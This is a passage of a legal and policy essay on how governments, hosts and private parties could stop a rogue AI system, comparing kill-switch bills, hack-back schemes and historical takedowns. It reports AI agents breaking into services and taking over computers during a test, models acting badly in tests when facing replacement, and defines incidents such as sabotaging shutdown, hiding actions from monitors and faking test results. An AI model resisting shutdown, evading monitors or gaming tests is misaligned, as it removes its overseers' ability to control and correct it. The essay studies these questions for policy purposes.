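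The disagreement has little bearing on whether people may stop a dangerous system. The law allows force against people who are about to kill someone, and an AI system could hardly be entitled to more protection than they are. Suspending the system also seems fairly mild even if it has interests, since somebody can restart it later from the same file, but deleting the last copy is a difficult case.

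Storing that copy costs a few hundred dollars a year at ordinary commercial prices for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. By keeping the copy, a government preserves the evidence and can avoid permanently destroying something that it later learns mattered.

At least one developer already does this for models it retires. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released to the public. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed about future models, without promising to act on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to old models, the models' value for research and the possibility that models have interests. Another reason was safety, because some of its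 models had behaved badly in tests with invented scenarios when they faced replacement. Anthropic hoped that a less final retirement would give them less reason to do so.

The commitment is a company policy that Anthropic wrote for orderly retirements and can change. It has no provision for a model that a court has declared dangerous, and it does not require anyone to run a preserved model again.

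A court could appoint a lawyer to argue against any permanent deletion, as courts sometimes do for people who cannot speak for themselves. The lawyer would not have to believe that the system had feelings, because the owner's creditors, the victims and future investigators may all have reasons to want the file kept. The best argument for deletion is that, although a stored file cannot run itself, a criminal or a hostile government could steal it and run it. If the authorities could not keep the last copy safe, even a court that thought the system might have interests would have good reason to order the copy destroyed.

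## Private action against hostile computers

Private parties have already disabled strangers' computers on a large scale. Microsoft did so in 2014 with a court's permission, and an anonymous programmer did so in 2017 without permission. A month after that programmer's best-known attack, a British researcher stopped a worldwide malware outbreak with a step so harmless that it needed no permission.

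### Microsoft and No-IP

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely. In June 2014 Microsoft set out to break up two botnets, which it blamed for attacks on more than 7.4 million Windows users, according to eWeek's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*. The botnets relied on No-IP, a service that gives a computer a fixed web name even if its numerical address keeps changing. Most of No-IP's roughly 18 million users had nothing to do with crime and used the service to reach a home computer or a security camera.

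Microsoft went to a federal court in Nevada without telling No-IP, and the judge gave it control of 23 of No-IP's most popular domain names. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, Microsoft meant to block about 18,000 names that the botnets were using and let all other traffic through. But Microsoft's servers failed under the load, and nearly five million innocent names stopped working, more than 250 for every hostile one.

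No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports that 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. One customer commented there that he used his cameras to check on his infirm mother, who lived alone. Techdirt's *Microsoft Insists That No-IP 'Outage' Was Due To A 'Technical Error'* (2014) reports that Microsoft blamed a "technical error". Microsoft soon announced that everything was working again, but No-IP says this was false. Microsoft returned 22 of the domains on 2 July and the last on 3 July, and service took up to another day to recover.

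The botnets did go down, but No-IP maintains that an email to its abuse team would have achieved the same, and that it had already banned many of the names on Microsoft's list. Microsoft had told the judge that the botnets' operators would move elsewhere if they heard about the case. EFF accepts that this might justify hiding the case from the operators, but not from No-IP, and Microsoft later agreed that No-IP had not knowingly been involved. No-IP was not in court, so nobody corrected Microsoft when it promised to let through traffic to other names "if there are any such sub-domains at all".

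This is a good test of the urgent, one-sided court order, and the result is mixed. The mistake lasted only days, because domain names can go back to their owner and No-IP's lawyers knew whom to call. But it happened even though a judge had approved the plan, one of the world's largest software companies carried it out, and the plan was designed to spare bystanders. A judge who hears a similar request about an AI system should ask for proof that the applicant can keep everybody else's service running, and ask who will pay if it can't. No-IP's announcement of the settlement mentioned no money for its customers, though several asked.

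### BrickerBot

In April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, an internet provider in California, lost their connections because something had disabled their modems. The company told them to exchange the modems at its offices, but it ran out of replacements. Tripwire reports that the repairs took almost two weeks.

The likely culprit was BrickerBot, a program that disabled badly secured devices before criminals could recruit them into botnets. Loeb (2017), writing for IBM, notes that the damage was sometimes permanent. The program's anonymous author, known as Janit0r, called the project Internet Chemotherapy and claimed to have disabled more than two million devices, according to Radware. Janit0r also took credit for an attack on customers of two Indian providers, and blamed the companies for leaving their equipment open. Janit0r was less certain about Sierra Tel. Slashdot's *US ISP Goes Down As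 Two Malware Families Go To War* quotes an email in which Janit0r pointed out that other malware had just infected the same modems and might have caused some of the trouble.

It is unclear whether any of this did good. The security company F5 had noticed a lull in attacks from hijacked household devices and wondered whether vigilante programs were responsible. Janit0r said they were, but F5 replied that it could only speculate without more data. The harm to Sierra Tel's customers is much better documented than any benefit to others.

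Janit0r targeted devices that a criminal might use later, whether or not they had already attacked anybody. The project was therefore closer to the Bushranging Act of 1830, which allowed arrests on suspicion, than to the outlawry of a named man. With legal permission, Janit0r might have had less reason to hide, and a customer with a dead modem might have known whom to complain to.

### The address that stopped WannaCry

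On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking the files on computers and demanding a ransom. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel appointments.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the WannaCry program tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and he registered it. His own account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), explains that this was routine. He had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year, mostly to count infected machines and warn their owners. He did not know that WannaCry shut itself down whenever it got an answer from that address. For a few minutes he believed that the registration had set the program off, because an employee told him so. The National Audit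 Office concluded that the attack could have caused more disruption if he had not acted.

Hutchins needed no immunity, because he bought an address that was for sale and touched nobody's computer. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that somebody was bound to register the address sooner or later. Buying it also got round the problem of copies, because every copy of that version checked the same address. A shared weakness like this would be the best thing a stranger could find in a rogue AI system, but it might not last. Hutchins warned that WannaCry's makers could remove the check and start again, much as the July agents replaced their message board.

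He also had trouble proving that he was on the right side. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to keep his servers from being mistaken for the criminals', but French police still seized two of them, thinking they were spreading WannaCry, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Pixel Envy's *WannaCry, Two Years Later*. An official register of people acting against a declared AI system would also help to prevent such mistakes, if police in other countries could read it.

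| | No-IP, 2014 | BrickerBot, 2017 | WannaCry, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Court order, without No-IP present | None | None needed |
| Result | Two botnets went down | Unclear, perhaps fewer attacks for a time | That version stopped spreading |
| Harm to bystanders | Nearly five million names cut off for days | More than two million devices disabled, on the author's count, some for good | None known |

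Permission does not explain the differences in harm. Microsoft had a judge's approval, yet by No-IP's count it cut off 1.8 million websites and devices, though only for a few days. Hutchins did no known damage because he never interfered with anyone else's property.

### The letters of marque bill

Governments once gave private shipowners letters of marque, commissions to capture enemy ships and keep part of the proceeds. The US Constitution still lets Congress grant them. On 15 July 2026 Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced bills to revive them for American hackers fighting foreign cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in only the next day, so the sponsors were thinking of foreign criminals, not escaped AI systems. Lee refers to "splitting the profits with the federal government" in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Senator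 Mike Lee's office, 2026).

Under the U.S. Senate's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, the President first identifies a "designated cyberthreat", which must be a foreign individual, group or entity responsible for cyberattacks on Americans or their property, or a sponsor of such attacks. Its name goes on a public registry. The President or a senior official can then commission as many private people and companies as they think necessary to disrupt the target's systems and seize its assets, provided these are outside the United States.

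Everyone who receives a letter must post a bond, which they can lose for breaking its terms, and must keep a log of their activities for at least five years. They may not knowingly act against an American citizen or entity. In return, nobody can sue them for an act that the letter expressly authorises. If a letter covered an attack on a gang's server, a court might have to decide whether it covered damage to a clinic that used the same server. The clause bars any "cause of action", which usually means a civil claim, so it is unclear whether it bars prosecution. If the server is abroad, Congress also cannot bind the courts there.

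The bill is unclear about who gets the recovered money. The government may take up to 15% of what a holder recovers to fund bounties, which suggests that the holder keeps the rest. But another clause sends any recovered money not spent on rewards to a fund for crime victims, and one stated purpose of the bill is to return stolen money to its owners. Someone without a letter can earn up to 5% of the recovered assets for information.

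The President can list a target without a judge's approval. The bill provides for no summons or hearing, no end date for listings, and no procedure for removal from the registry. This may never matter, since the bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) describes it as "going nowhere" by September.

### Could the President list an escaped American model?

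The bill probably would not cover a rogue AI system. An AI system is not an individual, and the bill does not define "entity", a word that lawyers normally use for organisations. Even if a court read "entity" broadly enough to include software, the entity would have to be foreign. The agents in the July attack came from a Californian company and ran in its own research environment. If one of them had copied itself to a server in another country, that would not obviously have made it foreign, any more than an American's car becomes foreign when its owner drives it to Canada.

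The President could list a person instead. If a foreign gang stole a model's weights and used them to attack American hospitals, the bill would clearly cover the gang, but the model would not be rogue, because it would be doing what its operator wanted. A foreign host might count as a sponsor, but only if it knowingly kept a rogue system running, and the bill would not reach a host in the United States. Anyone with a letter would also have to consider whether deleting an American company's weights was an operation against an American entity, which the bill forbids.

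An attacker's nationality is also one of the last things a victim finds out. On 13 July, Hugging Face could not have told the President where its attackers came from. It could reasonably have guessed that they were foreign, but that guess would have been wrong.

Congress could drop the word "foreign", but letters of marque were meant for use against outsiders. If the President could use them against an American company's property without a hearing, the company would have a strong constitutional objection.

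### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

Four weeks after Lee introduced his bill, President Trump set up a programme by memorandum, without waiting for Congress. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security take on vetted American companies as contractors. A company can propose an operation against a foreign criminal group, but an official from each department must review the proposal, and the company needs written approval before starting. The officials cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to an armed attack. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million. A company that finds its operation has hit an American, or a computer in the United States, must stop and report it at once.

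The memorandum's legal basis is quite different from Lee's. It relies on an exception in American computer crime law for authorised law enforcement work, and treats the companies as part of that work. In March, Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026) had pointed out in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* that no court has decided whether the exception covers private firms. The law firm Cooley warns in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) that the memorandum gives companies no immunity. A firm that followed its instructions could still face a lawsuit at home and a prosecution abroad.

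A participating firm could not keep what it seized. Robert Graham, who runs a security company, told his readers that this was not privateering because the old privateers kept part of the booty, The National reports. Hardy doubts that the best firms will join on these terms.

The memorandum does not provide for a public list of targets. CyberScoop quotes a critic named Ottenheimer, who objects that a group cannot know that the government has designated it. Ben Hall, by contrast, could read his name in the newspaper.

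An escaped American model would not qualify here either, because the target must be a foreign group. The memorandum is slightly broader than the bill because it allows for some activity directed at Americans, if a court or other authority gives any permission the law requires. This requirement is a safeguard for operations against foreign criminals and does not add a new kind of target.

### The argument over hacking back

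Americans have argued for more than a decade about "hacking back", in which a private company attacks the computers of whoever attacked it. A 2017 bill would have given such companies a defence to prosecution, and an August 2025 bill would have revived letters of marque. Neither became law.

The best argument for private help is that the government cannot deal with all the criminals. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, explains that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command have other work. That leaves hundreds of gangs that nobody is trying to stop. The United States lost $20.8 billion to cybercrime in 2025. Private firms may also have the skill to help. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes some as having intelligence capabilities close to a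 state's. But in *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, an NPR report carried by WNYC, a former defence official says that companies would probably be better at watching gangs than at disrupting them.

Supporters also expect private firms to be faster, but this is doubtful under the memorandum. Many gangs have some connection with a government, and CSIS warns that working it out could take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed. To avoid this delay, the memorandum assumes that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The assumption saves time but makes it easier to hit a foreign government by accident. Ottenheimer adds that it rewards companies for knowing as little as possible.

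The security writer Bruce Schneier, a long-standing opponent of hacking back, thinks the idea is "incredibly dumb". Schneier (2026) argues in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* that a computer that seems to be attacking may itself be a victim of whoever controls it, and that hacking back punishes people no court has convicted. Supporters can reply that the government has to choose or approve the target under both schemes. CSIS would go further and have officials give companies a list of permitted targets and the intelligence behind it. This is a fair answer to the worry that companies will name the wrong gang, but it helps less with finding the right machine, which is usually the harder problem with an AI agent.

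Critics also fear that a foreign government will retaliate. Uren considers this overblown, noting that even the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which governments carried out, brought no serious consequences for those responsible. That is decent evidence about relations between states, but it is less reassuring for a company's employees. According to CSIS, companies have asked what would happen if a drug cartel came after their staff. Vincent's shearers had similar reason to fear reprisals from Dan Morgan.

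The objection about bystanders is the hardest to answer. Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security firm Veracode, told NPR that he would not take part, because an attack on a criminal's data centre might also take down a hospital's servers. Supporters can point to the vetting, the written approval and the duty to stop. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official writing for Aspen Digital (2026), replies that approving an operation is not the same as supervising it. If an operation goes wrong, the company that made the mistake also has to notice it, stop and report itself.

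Lynch would rather expand police operations under warrant and court cases like Microsoft's. The No-IP case is awkward for that view but on balance supports it, because No-IP learned within hours who had taken its domains and had them back within days. A foreign hosting company that lost its servers to an operation under the memorandum might never find out who was responsible.

### The three licences compared

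| Feature | Act of 1865 | Bill of July 2026 | Memorandum of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | A judge, at the Attorney General's request | The President | Two officials, usually on a company's proposal |
| Notice to the target | Public summons, then proclamation | Public registry, no summons | None |
| Who may act | Anyone | Holders of a letter | Vetted American companies under contract |
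| Approval of each operation | No | Only if the letter requires it | Yes, in writing |
| Limits on force | Outlaw armed, or reasonably thought to be | Means "reasonably necessary", abroad only | No likely death, serious injury or armed attack |
| Protection from liability | For using a weapon to take the outlaw | From lawsuits over expressly authorised acts | None promised |
| Payment | Separate government rewards | Bounties, perhaps a share of seized assets | Whatever the contracts provide |
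| Bond | None | Compulsory | At least $1 million, if the departments require it |
| Records | None | Log for five years | Reports to the government |
| Payment to injured bystanders | None, except for horses and supplies | None | None |
| End date | One year, extended once | None | None |

The 2026 drafters took much more care than the colonial ones over who may act, but less over whether the target deserves it. A bushranger's case went before a judge, and he had a date on which he could surrender. A gang on Lee's registry gets neither safeguard, and the government might not even publicly name a group it selects under the memorandum. An AI law could combine the colonial procedure for choosing a target with the modern controls on those who pursue it. The arithmetic of large crowds is also a reason to limit the pursuit to a small number of skilled people.

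Neither American scheme would help a university engineer who finds a rogue agent at two in the morning. She has no letter of marque, her university has no contract, and she is unlikely to have $1 million for a bond. A specialist firm could obtain its commission in advance, but someone would still have to tell it which server to investigate.

The bond could also compensate people the company harms. Under both schemes, a company loses the bond if it breaks the bond's terms, but neither text gives any of the money to those people. A legislature could make the bond available to the clinic first, without waiting for the government to identify the rogue system's owner.

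Of everything in the two schemes, Lee's reward for informants best fits what happened in the colonies, where private people did more by giving information than by shooting. But he would pay it as a percentage of the assets recovered, and a rogue AI system may have none. For AI, the reward would need to be a fixed sum from public funds, like the colonial rewards.

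## Shutdown orders addressed to owners and hosts

Most of the lawmakers who took up the problem of rogue AI in 2026 wanted an official to order the company in control of a system to stop it, with no role for private hackers. The company can lawfully access its own machines and knows how they work, so nobody has to break into anything.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-developed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

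Only very large companies would be covered. The computing power used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The department would update the definitions every year.

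A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all its users, suspend a single account and shut down the whole system. It would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. When the department writes the detailed rules, it must also consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving a service that depends on it to an earlier version.

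The events of July 2026 support this part of the bill best. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues in a statement included in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that no law guarantees that companies can shut their systems down. OpenAI could shut its systems down, but it missed one version for four days. The bill would require the department to check, by audit or inspection, that a company had carried out an order.

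The Secretary of Homeland Security could make an emergency order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents would include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of damage. The bill also covers any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

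The company would then have to preserve the weights and the system's activity records, and warn users as far as practicable. Preserving the weights makes the order easier to defend, even to people who think AI systems might one day have rights. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that American law could allow the suspension of an AI system that was legally a person, provided somebody stored its weights and current state and reviewed the decision periodically. They think permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

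The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. An order could therefore be in force for a week before the Secretary has to review it, and for longer before a judge does.

After a hearing, disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the maximum daily rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the model in 25 days. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its model could in theory pay the fine and carry on, but the government could also sue for a court order.

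The bill gives no power or immunity to anybody else. An engineer at another company could not rely on it, and neither could a host that rents out machines but offers no covered model of its own. The bill also does not stop customers from suing a company that obeys a shutdown order, although a court would probably accept a binding government order as a defence.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, since otherwise somebody would have to introduce it again in January. Democrats had just won both houses and elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post in the House, which may help. However, President Trump had threatened to veto Democratic legislation (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats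 take Congress*, 2026). The Senate had also blocked a Republican proposal, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, in September.

### Would the bill have applied in July?

The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although Lieu's office presents it as an answer to that attack. As Broadband Breakfast points out, an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the bill is about systems that a company offers to others. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased prototype during a test.

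The department could have argued that the attack was no longer a test once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as happening in a "controlled environment". It could also have pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale and did a small part of the work. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing" without requiring a controlled environment, and OpenAI's lawyers would have had a fair chance of defeating an order.

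The timing may explain the poor fit. The draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut the agents out and eight days before OpenAI went public about the incident, so it cannot have been written with the incident in mind.

### The export order of June 2026

The US government had already taken two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline without any new law, through an order that barred foreigners from them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and covered even the company's own foreign employees. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that the company had disabled both models for everyone by midnight. An order to a company that is able and willing to obey can therefore work in under seven hours, less than the half-day a court might need to declare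 a target.

The legal basis was weaker. The department used a rule that lets it tell a particular company by letter that it needs an export licence. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, nobody has settled whether an AI company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from a foreigner.

The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the facts. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of Rozenshtein's argument, reports that the government relied on a partner's demonstration of a jailbreak (a way round a model's safety training) that could help someone build a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that regulators already knew about it and that competing models had it too. No independent body had to decide who was right before the models went offline. The department ended the order on 30 June, according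 to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, argues that the shutdown also hurt defenders who were using the models against cyberattacks. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a trusted process for assessing such risks and the lack of proportionate remedies when officials find one.

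The government was worried about what people might do with the models, neither of which had escaped anyone's control, so the order is a weak precedent for a rogue system. The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse where inspectors can check serial numbers. In June the chokepoint was Anthropic, because all users had to go through the company, but a copy of the weights on someone else's computer would have kept running.

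Lieu's office also claims that its bill would deal with the problem behind the June order. That is doubtful, because a user's trick for misusing a model does not clearly match any of the bill's four kinds of incident. The bill leaves the export rules unchanged, so a future administration could use them again.

### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published an expert panel's plan that would let California shut down AI agents in an emergency. According to Newsweek, the plan also recommends independent audits and would cut companies' deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The deadline for reporting an imminent catastrophic risk would stay at 24 hours.

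Faster reporting might matter more than the shutdown power. If OpenAI had learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and taken the full 15 days Lieu's bill allows, the government would have heard on 4 August, after the company had finished shutting everything down. But neither deadline starts until the company knows what has happened.

Congress could still overrule this part of the plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bill before the House, would stop states from adding new duties on incident reporting and audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under a later summary from one of the bill's sponsors, states could keep stricter rules. No new bill text had followed by late November.

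Parag Amin, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek, compared a compulsory kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep. The comparison is reasonable for the duty to install one. But anyone in the building, including a visitor, may use a fire extinguisher, while only the company or the state would control an AI kill switch.

### The British amendment

British legislators went further by also covering companies that fail to do their part. An amendment from Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let the government take "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister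 would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

Data centres and AI companies would have to install the equipment they need to obey shutdown orders, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular drills. Failing to do so would be an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. If the minister reasonably believed that somebody was committing or about to commit this offence, the minister "or a person designated" by the minister could close the premises and turn off the systems. The owner could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

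The minister can use this step-in power only if the operator has committed an offence. The offence covers failures of preparation, and the amendment does not clearly make it a crime to disobey the shutdown order. If an operator had prepared properly but its AI system had locked it out, it might have committed no offence, in which case the minister would have no right to step in. A court might stretch the wording by treating the lockout as proof of inadequate equipment, but the drafters could easily have covered operators that were unable to obey.

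The Labour MP Alex Sobel had earlier proposed almost the same clause in the House of Commons, with the support of eleven MPs from several parties, according to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026). Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The headline quotes a remark about "super intelligences created in the US", which points to the main practical weakness of any British switch, that Britain cannot close a data centre in Virginia. A switch could still protect British hospitals from a system running in Leeds, so this weakness is only a reason not to rely on the switch alone.

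Clement-Jones also wants the government to review whether good-faith security workers need a defence under the Computer Misuse Act. His amendment mentions only section 1, on unauthorised access. The university engineer who cut off a server would be in much more trouble for impairing it than for accessing it, and a defence to section 1 would not cover impairment.

### Australia's power to step in

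Australia already has the power that the British amendment only partly creates. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament strengthened in 2021, lets the Home Affairs Minister authorise an order telling a company what to do when a serious cyber incident affects an essential service, such as a water supply. The minister can do this only if no other regulatory system offers a practical answer, and disobeying the order is a crime.

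If the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident and an order would not be enough, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to act directly on the company's computers. The agency's staff may disconnect a machine or alter its data. The Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must both agree, and the authorisation lasts no more than 20 days. The Act protects agency staff who act in good faith, and a company that follows an order in good faith cannot be sued for damages.

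This is close to what the engineer needed. The agent was attacking a water utility, and the Act also covers businesses that store data for others, so the government could probably have reached the hosting company's server. However, someone would first have had to alert the government and find three ministers in the middle of the night.

A government cannot intervene in an incident it has not heard about, whatever powers it has. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, but nobody told the Australian government until September. Telling the government earlier would have made more difference than giving it another emergency power.

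### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. The lawmakers' proposals do contain answers, but some are poor.

Lieu's bill leaves the decision to one cabinet member, and the June order shows why that is worrying. Small Wars Journal describes open political hostility towards Anthropic at the time. It also notes that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had argued days earlier that the government should have such a power, with protection against arbitrary use. An opponent of the order asked in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* who gets to use such a switch and on what evidence.

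A company that loses its main product for several weeks may never win back those customers, even if a court later reverses the shutdown order. Supporters can still argue that an emergency leaves no time for a hearing first. The colonial Acts divided the decision among three officials. A modern law could let a minister act alone for the first 48 hours, for example, and make the order lapse unless a judge then confirmed it. The public would be no less safe in the first two days, and the government would have to produce its evidence while people still remembered the facts.

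Lieu's bill limits what an order shuts off better than its critics might expect, because it requires companies to be able to suspend a single account. Narrow orders are only possible if companies have built the means to carry them out. The June order became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. Even with those means in place, the Secretary might not know which account or copy was dangerous, and would then be tempted to stop everything. The bill asks the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules. It does not require the Secretary to weigh that risk before each order, beyond the requirement of proportionality.

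The hardest question is when an order is justified. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any pursuit of an unintended goal, and AI models pursue such goals fairly often in small ways. An agent that faked a test result to finish a programming job would arguably qualify. But a much narrower definition might require the government to wait until ten people had died. The British amendment has a better test because it sets a high threshold, a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption or severe harm to human life, without requiring the harm to have happened.

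Lawyers and technologists also object, in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, that a kill switch would create new risks for infrastructure. They would rather regulators concentrated on testing, security and resilience. A criminal who stole the means to shut down a model that many hospitals use could do a great deal of harm. But AI companies can already turn off their own models, and Lieu's bill has the government send an order and leaves the controls with the company, so it would add less of this risk than the title suggests. The risk would grow if the government held a switch of its own.

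### When no company can obey

The Washington Examiner article opens with an imaginary AI system that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. The people trying to stop it are locked out, so ordering them to shut it down would achieve nothing.

Bill Gates told NBC that AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down" do not yet exist, Giella reports, and he prefers compulsory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism. The agents in July did take over computers, but Gates was right on the more important point, because OpenAI could shut them down once it knew about them. Monitoring would have helped more than a switch in that case, but it would help much less if the next system were running on a stranger's machines.

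Even a less dramatic case can leave the government with nobody to order who could stop the agent. In the Brown University example of a fine-tuned agent in a shared data centre, the firm that lost control probably earns far less than $500 million from the model, so Lieu's bill would not cover the firm. The bill would cover the model's developer, which cannot reach the data centre's machines. The data centre's operator could stop the agent within minutes, but renting out machines would not bring the operator under the bill.

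A shutdown order also needs a named recipient, and before 20 July nobody could have told the Secretary which company to contact. Lieu's article *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) reports that the agents used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services on their way to Hugging Face. Each of those services could have suspended the accounts involved without knowing whose agents they were.

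The table sorts these cases by who is left to act. The last column is a judgment about what would help.

| Situation | Who could still stop the system | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has lost access, but the host answers | The host's staff | Immunity for the host |
| Nobody knows the owner, but the host answers | The host's staff | A notice with technical traces, and immunity |
| The host refuses | Officials at the data centre | A state power to step in |
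| Nobody at the host answers | On-call officials, or a stranger who has found the machine | Quick official permission, or an open licence |
| The host is abroad and will not help | That country's authorities | An agreement between governments |
| Copies run on thousands of private machines | The owner of each machine | Public warnings, with any legal power reaching only some copies |

### Immunity for hosts

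A host can usually switch off its own machines without committing a crime, so it faces much less legal danger than the engineer, but it can still be sued. If the data centre in the Brown example disconnects a paying customer who turns out to be innocent, the customer may demand compensation for every hour of lost business. The host therefore has a good reason to wait for proof, which gives the agent more time.

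The Australian protection for companies that follow an order would remove most of this fear. A legislature could extend it to a host that acts before receiving an order, if the host has records of an attack in progress, uses a reversible measure and immediately reports to the authorities and the customer. The protection should end as soon as an official tells the host to reconnect the machine.

Some hosts would abuse shutdown orders by cutting off a customer they disliked or who owed them money. But the customer would know who had done it, and the records would show whether there had been an attack. The host also knows which other customers share the machine, so it is less likely than a stranger to cut off a clinic by accident. If the host has to cut off the clinic anyway, the clinic would need compensation from public funds or an industry levy.

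Immunity would not persuade a dishonest or indifferent host to act. The law would need to require hosts to search after a notice, and the state would need to be able to send its own staff as a backup.

### A state power, or permission by telephone

The Australian model suits cases where a host refuses a shutdown order. Trained people act for an agency that the courts and Parliament can hold responsible, and they can guard the machine afterwards so that nobody reconnects it. The government must also be able to find enough trained people. An agency that can send five teams could not quickly shut down 500 machines, and it could not shut down a data centre in a country that refuses to cooperate.

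It is also badly suited to the engineer's problem, in which the attack is under way and the host is asleep. An open licence would let her act as soon as a court had declared the system rogue, but the British phrase "a person designated" suggests something narrower. The engineer could telephone a duty officer, who might need ten minutes to try the hosting company once more, look at her records and designate her to disconnect one named server for two hours. She would have the same immunity as a government employee for that step only.

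The duty officer would also know about the other calls. If most callers had decided to leave a server alone because of the clinic's patients, the officer could weigh their reasons before letting another engineer go ahead. The officer could also tell a caller that the developer was about to stop every copy at once. With an open licence, these people might not know about one another.

The arrangement would fail if the attack took down the telephone network or the officer's computers. But an open licence would probably fail then too, since nobody could check the official list.

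A better argument for the open licence is the delay when a rogue system runs on many machines. If it were running on 500 machines whose hosts did not answer, ten-minute calls would take one officer more than 83 hours, and ten officers more than eight. People who had found a copy would be waiting on hold while it attacked somebody. A government could let officers approve a group of machines at once, or let experienced engineers register in advance and get automatic permission for reversible steps. Either change would make the scheme faster and a little more like an open licence, but the officers would catch fewer mistakes.
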